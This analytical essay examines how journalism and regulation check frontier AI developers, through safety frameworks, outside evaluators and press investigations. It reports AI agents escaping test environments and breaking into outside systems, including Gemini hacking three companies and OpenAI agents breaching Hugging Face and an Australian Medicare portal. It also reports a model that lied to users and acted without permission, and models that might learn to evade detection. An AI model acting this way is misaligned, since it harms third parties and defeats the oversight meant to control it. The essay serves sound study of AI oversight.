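# Journalism and regulation as external checks on frontier AI developers, and the limits of each

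## What an external check is and what it has to achieve

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each developer decides for itself when to release a model to the public or to selected customers. Journalists and regulators are the two main groups of outsiders who can find out that a developer has behaved unsafely and impose consequences on it.

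Developers themselves regard the stakes as high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a model by adjusting its billions of internal parameters on huge amounts of text and other data. Staff then use it inside the company for programming, research and tests, often well before customers can. The model can do damage even at this stage.

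OpenAI's document is a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It rates a capability High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented one.

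OpenAI begins with automated tests, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. For a model that crosses a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could occur, what safeguards exist against it, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Nobody outside the company and its board has a vote at any step. The same process covers some agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI uses only internally. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

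Outsiders can normally read only a developer's safety framework and its system cards, which report a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks intellectual property or safety requires them. Employees, but not the public, can ask for a summary of what the advisory group recommended. The developer also decides which models get a system card. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, on the ground that it was not a frontier model. The information gap is the difference between what a developer knows about its models and what outsiders can learn. The developer decides how large that gap is, except where a statute requires disclosure.

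In spring 2026 Anthropic voluntarily held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company said could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to a handful of infrastructure providers so that they could repair their systems first. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* approved of this choice but objected that no regulator could have required it and no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model widely.

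### Four things a check has to do

An external check is a person or body outside the developer that can detect unsafe conduct or bring consequences for it, without needing the developer's permission. Permission matters because a developer that can end the scrutiny at any time tends to tolerate it only while there is little to find.

To protect anyone, a check has to do four things:

1. Detect the conduct. Somebody outside has to learn that the company skipped a test, that a safeguard failed, or that a model did harm in internal use.
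2. Establish it well enough to act on. A reporter needs documents or witnesses that an editor will stand behind. An agency needs evidence that will hold up in court.
3. Impose a cost or a halt. The cost can be reputational, when users, staff, investors or officials think worse of the company. It can also be a legal sanction, meaning a fine, order or restriction that an authority can impose by law.
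4. Do all of this before the harm occurs, or at least before it spreads.

A check must meet all four demands to work, so one that is fairly good at each can still be poor overall. If it meets each demand in seven cases out of ten, and success at one doesn't affect success at another, it meets all four in about 24 per cent of cases. The demands also conflict, because firmer proof takes longer to gather, and a regulator who waits for it may act too late to prevent the damage.

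A penalty imposed after a careless release can still influence the developer beforehand, because a company that expects a heavy fine has a reason to take care. This works only if the company believes that outsiders would discover the carelessness, could prove it, and would follow through with a penalty.

Some checks operate before a model is released, while the developer can still hold it back, and others operate afterwards, on what the model has done. Under Just Security's proposal, a regulator would test models before release, much as financial supervisors run stress tests on banks, and could keep them off the market, but it would not regulate training. The best argument for acting this early is that once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies.

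The United States has a weaker version. Newsday (2026) reported that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the federal government examine a model's national security risks for up to a month before release, but developers' participation is voluntary. Three months later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish the framework for that review.

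Checks before release have two gaps that later checks must cover. First, tests miss some of what a model can do. OpenAI itself treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do. Second, some harm occurs before release. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), agents at several developers escaped their test environments in 2026, and some reached live systems belonging to others. A regulator that steps in only when a company wants to sell a model cannot prevent such incidents.

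### Voluntary commitments and their revision

External checks would be less necessary if developers reliably kept strict rules of their own, but two of the leading developers have loosened theirs.

OpenAI issued its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December 2023 and called it a "living document". Goldman and Kahn recount that the company said at the time it would not release any model it rated above "medium risk". The April 2025 revision allows OpenAI to release a model rated High once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade and manipulate people, instead addressing that risk through its terms of use and monitoring after release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company also added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if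 another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Goldman and Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model once a rival had done so, but the clause sets conditions. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, acknowledge the change publicly, find that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Outsiders can see whether OpenAI has made the acknowledgement, but OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has risen.

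Experts disagreed about the revision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models that someone has adapted through further training). He still welcomed the update overall and noted that nobody had strictly required OpenAI to do this work. An anonymous researcher thought it was reasonable to drop persuasion, which is hard to measure before release. Adler's remark matters most here because, without a requirement to have the framework, nobody outside OpenAI could enforce an objection when the company rewrote it.

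Anthropic's case is starker, since it gave up a promise to stop. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 the company committed itself to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* sets out. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

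- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
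- One company might be unable to meet the highest safeguards alone, such as protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers.

An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor repeated in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic has replaced the pledge with goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and it grades its own progress towards them. It also offers more disclosure than before. It has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, to have outside experts review the report with little or nothing blacked out. Anthropic appoints those experts, and in February 2026 it said that its current models did not yet require the review. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists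 four more revisions by 8 July.

None of this proves that Anthropic acted in bad faith. It gave serious reasons publicly, and it can point to results of the old policy. To comply with that policy, Anthropic built filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. A published promise also lets reporters compare a company's conduct with what it said it would do. But only Anthropic could have enforced its promise to stop, and such a promise matters most when rivals are close behind, which is also when a company has the most to lose by keeping it.

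### The developers' own incentives

After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, took the opposite view in September 2026. He argued, in Fladgate's paraphrase, that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinated intervention.

Some evidence supports him. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned successor to its leading model, after the new version proved good at lying to users in internal tests, as the company acknowledged on 28 September. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". No authority had ordered OpenAI to withhold it, or Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. But there is also reason to be cautious about developers who ask for coordination. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies seeking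 an exemption from antitrust law while lobbying for new rules could look as if they were "moat digging", or protecting their position against newcomers.

Still, the Astra case supports a narrower claim than Zuckerberg's. A model that lies to its users is a bad product, and paying customers would have noticed. A developer has less incentive to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers, such as a hospital that criminals attack with a model's help. That harm affects the developer mainly through lawsuits, regulators and bad press, so a good part of the developer's "natural" incentive comes from external checks. Several of Zuckerberg's peers were also less confident than he was. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's call. As Semafor noted in February, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already suggested that no company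 could slow down alone without regulators stepping in.

The White House sided largely with self-restraint. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team verify that the monitoring works, engage an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and set up a board committee to receive the reports. The accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* quoted Trump praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the deal, though she has a financial interest because she runs a firm that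 sells AI audits. On 9 October the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) suggested that Trump's resistance to binding requirements was shifting.

### Two hard cases

The accord relies on outside evaluators, who may or may not count as external checks. After signing it, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these evaluators can receive unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo is to assess whether models might covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is to examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers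 intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

This access is better for detecting trouble than any a reporter can hope to get. It also addresses a problem that evaluators had raised. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon be unable to verify developers' claims about loss of control. A month later, in its account of testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it would not be reassured if a later model showed far less bad behaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection rather than become safer. METR saw no way for ordinary tests before release to distinguish the two, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

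But OpenAI decides which evaluators get access. Under its 2025 framework, it turns to third parties if it decides a release warrants deeper testing. In August 2026, it announced a review of its approach to third-party testing, including how it agrees on scope and handles requests for lowered safeguards. An invited evaluator therefore does not meet the definition of an external check, however good its work. It can impose consequences only by publishing. If its agreement with the developer leaves it free to publish, it can produce evidence that a reporter or regulator may act on. Goodfire, for example, will publish its findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

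The definition is arguably too strict, because a developer that has let evaluators in may find it embarrassing to shut them out again, and the embarrassment might constrain it almost as well as a law. We can test this against the record of the UK's AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023 to evaluate the most advanced models. Developers submit their models by agreement.

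IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute access beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out. Anthropic had not explained why when the article appeared. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had examined them. A senior official justified the request by saying "they're American companies", according to a Politico report cited in Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

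Washington reversed the request in October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). In December the institute was again publishing tests of OpenAI's newest models (Help Net Security, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

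Embarrassment had some effect. The refusal made the news, British officials complained, and Fladgate saw growing pressure to give the institute a statutory basis. But Anthropic still launched the model, and the institute's access turned out to depend on a foreign government as well as on the companies. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended giving the institute a statutory basis. If the statute also gave it the right to demand models, the institute would meet the definition of an external check, at least for developers subject to British law.

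## How reporters find out what developers have not disclosed

Reporters have less access to developers' work than Britain's AI Security Institute does. No developer has agreed to give them unreleased models, and they have no legal power to demand documents. They rely on what people tell them and on the documents they can obtain.

Exposure means making public a fact that a developer had not disclosed, and most news about AI companies does not do this. A newspaper that summarises a system card or repeats a company's account of an incident is relaying what the developer chose to reveal, when it chose to reveal it. Relaying cannot uncover what a developer has not disclosed, but it is useful because few people read system cards and officials follow the news. Emails in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that in September 2026 an employee of an Australian minister used press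 coverage to work out how soon OpenAI might announce a breach of a government website.

A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask what the public would have learned without the reporter's work. The answer is usually clear, but the Wall Street Journal's report on the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a borderline case.

### Insiders, documents, promises and tests

Employees know the most, because they run the tests and sit in the meetings. A few speak under their own names. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on long-term risks, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Readers can judge a named critic's motives and knowledge, but the critic usually has to stay general because he has signed a confidentiality agreement. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining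 that such agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories offered few details.

Employees who speak anonymously can be more specific. The cost is that readers have to trust the reporter's judgement of them.

Documents solve part of this problem. A contract or an email has a date and often a signature, and a reporter can compare it with what the company claims. But it only shows what somebody wrote or approved, and people don't always act on what they have written. Some useful documents become public without a leak. The Australian emails did because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for them, and the government tabled almost 100 pages in parliament.

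Reporters can also check a company's promises against its conduct, and sometimes both are public. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's account of a cyberattack by its models with the company's risk policy. Safety experts thought the models might have crossed into a category for which the policy required a temporary halt to development. The article required no leaks, but it depended on OpenAI having described the attack honestly.

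More often, the public can see only what a developer promised. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of its computing power over four years to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Outsiders cannot see how a company allocates its computing power, so Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) had to rely on insiders for its finding that the company never kept this promise.

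In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, which applied the same method to OpenAI's whole history. It collected documented concerns about the company's governance, leadership and culture. Most of the material came from earlier journalism, legal filings and open letters, so it revealed little new, but it let readers who hadn't followed years of news compare what OpenAI had promised with what it later did.

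Finally, a reporter can test the product, which takes only an account and time. In April 2025 Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal reported on hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots. In some of them, the chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests contrived but restricted what such accounts could do. Anyone can repeat a test like this, so it needs no anonymous source. But a reporter can test only released models. Testing can show that a safeguard fails, but not that the company skipped an evaluation or how it uses its models internally.

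### Vox on OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a new version of the model behind ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. Within days, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had resigned. Leike's first public explanation was "I resigned," and other former employees said almost nothing. On 17 May, Piper (2024) explained their silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. She had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, which barred them for life from criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, which for many was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, confirmed publicly that he had given up a large sum to leave without signing.

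OpenAI did not reply before publication. A spokesperson then told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told her that this was a change of policy as they understood it. On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling vested equity. He apologised and said that OpenAI had never used it and that he hadn't known about it.

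Four days later, Vox published a follow-up, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, that cast doubt on the second part of that answer. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that handled OpenAI's equity. The papers allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its sole discretion. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that let the employee keep the equity only by signing a release within 60 days. Kwon told staff that the provision went back to 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

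The papers also showed how OpenAI had pressured people to sign. In two cases it gave them seven days. When one man refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead warned him that he could not take part in future sales of it. Such sales may be the only way to turn equity in a private company into money.

Altman's signature proves that he had approved the clauses, though he may not have read them, since chief executives sign many papers that their lawyers prepare. OpenAI did not answer Vox's question about whether his statement contradicted the documents.

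In a 23 May memo seen by CNBC and reported by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity or enforce the clauses against criticism. It also removed those clauses from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) specified that the release covered a majority of past employees. The release excluded those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them. When Vox published its follow-up, OpenAI had not promised to keep future equity sales open to critics. It said only that former employees had always been eligible and that it didn't expect this to change.

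Within six days of the first article, the developer dropped a policy that had stood for about five years. The case matters because the agreements had silenced the people best placed to report unsafe conduct, and reporters would need those people as sources again, even though the case did not directly concern the safety of a model.

### Two reports on testing time, July 2024 and April 2025

The Washington Post reported on 12 July 2024, in an article the Sun Journal reprinted, that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressed to rush GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a May launch date. Its sources were three people familiar with the matter, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which was about five months old when the model launched.

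The Post also obtained an account from another unnamed source, a member of OpenAI's preparedness team. He confirmed that the evaluations had taken a single week. He thought this was enough time to complete them, but conceded that the schedule had been "squeezed". The team had prepared by doing trial runs and booking human evaluators in several cities. It had warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. In April, it had agreed with senior executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

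Those details make the episode look better managed than the first three sources suggested. Nobody claimed that GPT-4o had failed a test, and the employees who complained had expected it to pass. The Post established that OpenAI had set the launch date first and then fitted the evaluation in before it. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners and said it had committed to allowing more time in future.

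Nine months later, in April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) cast doubt on that commitment by describing a much broader change. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), which summarised the report, eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, and that tests were less thorough and had fewer resources. OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted a current tester who called the new pace "reckless".

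OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. A machine can run thousands of test questions overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 could cover more than a week did in 2023. But automation helps least with slow work, such as having experts probe a model for abilities nobody has thought to test for. Outsiders had little to judge the testing by except its length, which is a poor measure of quality.

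The two articles also differed in timing. The Post reported the rushed test of GPT-4o two months after the model's release, too late to affect the launch. The Financial Times published on 11 April, before the release of the model in question. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identified that model, which testers had only days to evaluate, as o3. OpenAI still released o3 on 16 April, and it defended the shorter schedule instead of promising a longer one.

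### The Wall Street Journal's two stories of September 2026

On 18 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal revealed that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May. Irregular, an Israeli firm that evaluates models for several developers, had been measuring Gemini's skill at cyberattacks. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* attributes the failure to a mistake in Irregular's set-up, which left the test connected to the internet. The test's fictional target also happened to share its name with a real company.

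Irregular told Google about the intrusions in late July. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google confirmed them only after the Journal asked. Google said it had seen no need to tell the public because the intrusions had done no damage. It also said it didn't regard them as misalignment, since the model had stopped each time once it recognised that the company was real. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which outside researchers look for security flaws and report them to the owner.

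The comparison to a bug bounty is weak because a company that runs one invites people to look for flaws, and these three companies had not. Outsiders can't check the claim about damage, since neither Google nor Irregular would name the companies or the version of Gemini. However, Google had already informed the three companies and the federal authorities, so the Journal's report revealed the matter only to the public.

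The Journal's article informed the public but changed little in practice. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Irregular had altered its testing processes. Irregular's spokesperson said in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that the repairs were made "weeks ago". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed incidents linked to Irregular, and without the article the public would have thought that Google had avoided the problem.

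The second story appeared ten days later, on 28 September, when the Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model misled users about what it had done and tended to carry on with tasks without asking for permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it also sometimes turned to outside tools when that was unsafe. Part of the trouble came from an improvement that made the model less inclined to give up on hard tasks, because a model that persists is also more likely to push past its limits.

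Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* calls the Journal's report an exclusive. The report counts as exposure under the definition because the public first heard of the decision from a newspaper, but it is weak evidence that the press can uncover a dangerous model before release. The Journal relied on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who described the test results on the record and also gave a statement to other media. The Journal may have learned of the decision from insiders before OpenAI chose to explain itself, or OpenAI may have offered the story. Either way, OpenAI had already decided, and it was about to hold its annual developer conference, where people would have asked about its next model. The report resembles an announcement more than the Gemini story does.

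### How the agent incidents of 2026 became public

The Gemini intrusions were part of a series in 2026 in which AI agents from four developers accessed outside systems without permission. Most of the dates are public, so it is possible to compare the press with other ways such facts come out.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it disclosed this within days. Most of what the public knows about the agents' conduct comes from investigators to whom OpenAI gave access afterwards. METR, one of the outside evaluators that later signed an agreement with OpenAI, found that about 700 agents had taken part.

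Other developers then disclosed incidents. On 30 July, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic said that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April. Meta described its own incident in August and stressed that it had involved neither an escape from a test environment nor a sophisticated attack. Information about two more cases came from OpenAI in September. One was an intrusion in May into RubyGems, which distributes software for the programming language Ruby. In the other, on 20 September, an agent in training got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring issued an alert after 15 minutes, staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, and the company published an account on 25 September.

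The Australian case has the fullest record. On 18 June, American time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It reached some non-public files but no patient records. Nobody in Australia noticed. OpenAI found the incident by 12 August, while reviewing billions of agent runs, and on 10 September it emailed a public mailbox for security tips. An official read the message the next afternoon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard of it on 19 September, and he told the public on 24 September.

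| Incident | Date of event | Made public | First public disclosure by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July | Anthropic | Up to 4 months |
| OpenAI agents, RubyGems | May | By 19 September | OpenAI | Under 5 months |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | 18 September | Wall Street Journal | About 4 months |
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister | 14 weeks |
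| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role by 24 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI for its own role | Under a week; under two weeks |
| Meta model, outside systems | Unclear | August | Meta | Unclear |
| OpenAI agent in training, public chatbot | 20 September | 25 September | OpenAI | 5 days |

The press was the first to disclose one of the seven cases. Developers disclosed four themselves, and victims disclosed the other two, one of them a government. The delay before disclosure was shortest in the two cases that were detected immediately, one by OpenAI's monitoring in September and the other by Hugging Face in July. In the others, much of the delay passed before the developer knew about the incident. Google learned of Gemini's intrusions about two months after they happened, and OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the Medicare breach. Even a reporter with excellent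 sources inside either company could not have learned of these incidents from them during that time, because the companies did not yet know.

Even when developers knew about an incident, they could choose whether and when to disclose it, and their records vary. Google said nothing for about seven weeks, until the Journal called. OpenAI waited four weeks before it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. It told ITPro that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six reports, but the Medicare breach wasn't among them. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that the framework's design explains the omission, since it puts incidents that affect third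 parties on a "Slow Track". A slow track is reasonable because announcing a flaw before the victim has repaired it invites others to exploit it, but it also means that the incidents of most concern to outsiders can take the longest to reach them.

Governments also have reasons to keep quiet. On 18 September the official in charge of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. Ministers' staff worried that the company might go public before they were ready. Six days later Albanese announced the breach and rebuked OpenAI for the delay. The rebuke was justified, but his own government had by then known for nearly two weeks. Australians could judge both sides once ABC News had obtained an email from OpenAI and Senator Payman's request had brought out further papers in November. The press was late, but it supplied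 evidence that neither OpenAI nor the government had volunteered.

The count of one in seven covers only incidents that somebody disclosed, and nobody knows how many others there were. The disclosures were not independent either. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI reviewed its agents' past conduct after the Hugging Face attack made headlines, and that the review uncovered the Medicare breach. Irregular also warned its clients after the first reports of that attack. A single victim's announcement thus seems to have prompted several companies to check their records. It is impossible to separate the pressure created by the attack from the pressure created by the coverage, but an incident is harder for a company to treat as a private matter when it is on front pages.

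### Anonymous sources and mistakes

The Washington Post and the Financial Times both relied on unnamed sources for their reports on testing. The Post's sources feared retaliation, and whistleblower law gave them uncertain protection. Readers can't tell whether an unnamed source took part in the tests or heard about them secondhand, or whether the source has a grudge. People who are content with their employer seldom contact reporters, so anonymous accounts tend to be critical.

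Several sources are better than one only if they learned what they know independently. Suppose that an account like those given to the Financial Times is three times as likely to reach a reporter if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent accounts then raise the odds that the claim is true by a factor of 27, and eight raise them by more than 6,000. If all eight people heard the story from the same colleague, their accounts together raise the odds only threefold. A newspaper can find out whether its sources are independent by asking each one how he knows, but its readers see only that there were eight.

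The companies nevertheless confirmed the main facts in these cases. OpenAI acknowledged the equity provision, the single week of testing for GPT-4o, and the shortening of its evaluations, and Google confirmed the intrusions. Each company instead disputed what the facts meant, such as whether a week was enough or whether the incident deserved an announcement. Anonymous sources are weakest on these questions. They can establish that a test took a week, but whether a week was too short is a technical judgement, and the evidence for it stays inside the company. These cases also don't show that such reports are always accurate. They became well known partly because the companies confirmed them, and outsiders would find it much harder to settle a mistaken report that a developer flatly denied.

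Outlets made the plainest errors when they repeated stories. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the Medicare intrusion to 18 July, a month later than the documents show. If that date were correct, OpenAI would have taken 54 days to tell Australia, not 84. Hindustan Times' headline, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, describes the victims as AI companies, although Google had not identified them and the article itself calls them only companies.

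Repetition can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Within days of the Financial Times' report, several other sites, including City AM and The Decoder, had repeated its claim about OpenAI's testing, all relying on the same eight people.

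## When bad publicity changes what a developer does

OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel former employees' equity within days of Vox's first article, but it defended its shorter safety tests after the Financial Times reported on them. Both stories embarrassed the company, so embarrassment alone cannot explain why it backed down only in the first case.

A damaged reputation harms a developer only when somebody acts on it, for instance by cancelling a subscription or resigning. Whether publicity changes a developer's conduct should therefore depend on how much the developer stands to lose from such reactions, and on how much it would have to give up to act more safely.

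### Who can make a developer pay

*Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, in which customers often cancelled or moved to a rival. Companies that buy AI models usually spend more than households, but they find it harder to leave once they have built a model into their own software.

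Staff can leave too, and rivals are keen to hire them. OpenAI's exit agreements didn't affect ChatGPT users, but they mattered a great deal to the company's staff and potential recruits. Pressure from staff is therefore a more likely explanation for OpenAI's quick retreat than fear of losing customers.

Investors are harder to predict. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* cites marketing professor Scott Galloway's argument that a drop in OpenAI's subscriber numbers could affect the wider stock market. But investors also lose money when a developer delays a release to make it safer, so they may press for faster releases.

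Officials can respond to bad publicity with an investigation or a law. They are also customers, and they don't always want what the public wants. In early 2026 Anthropic asked the US Department of Defense to guarantee that it would not use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), the Trump administration refused and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. Many users then left OpenAI for Anthropic, so the request that damaged Anthropic's standing with the government also improved its standing with the public.

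### A model with reporters and no regulator

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, asked whether pressure from users could make developers act safely without a regulator. One of their everyday examples was from May 2024, when Google's search engine suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. Google improved the feature after the mockery spread from social media to newspapers. Another was from 2019, when the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors were listening to private recordings from Siri, the company's voice assistant. Apple apologised and began asking users for permission first.

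The model uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when people copy whoever is doing better. It has a population of developers and a population of users. In each round, one user meets one developer, who has made either a safe or an unsafe product. A safe product costs the developer an extra c to make. If the user adopts the product, the developer gains b either way. The user loses more from an unsafe product than they gain from a safe one.

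Users cannot tell which kind of product they are being offered. Some always adopt it, some never do, and the rest follow a news outlet's recommendation. A reliable outlet investigates developers and judges them correctly with probability q, but users have to give something up to use it. An unreliable outlet requires nothing from users and is no more accurate than a coin toss.

| How the user decides | Chance of adopting a safe product | Chance of adopting an unsafe product |
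|---|---|---|
| Always adopts | 1 | 1 |
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 |
| Follows an unreliable outlet | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Follows a reliable outlet | q | 1 − q |

A condition for safe development follows from these payoffs. Let s be the share of users who follow reliable outlets. All other users adopt safe and unsafe products equally often, so a developer that becomes safe gains nothing from them. Among the followers of reliable outlets, the chance of adoption rises from 1 − q to q, which is an increase of 2q − 1. The developer gains b from each adoption, so safe development pays only if

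(2q − 1) × b × s > c.

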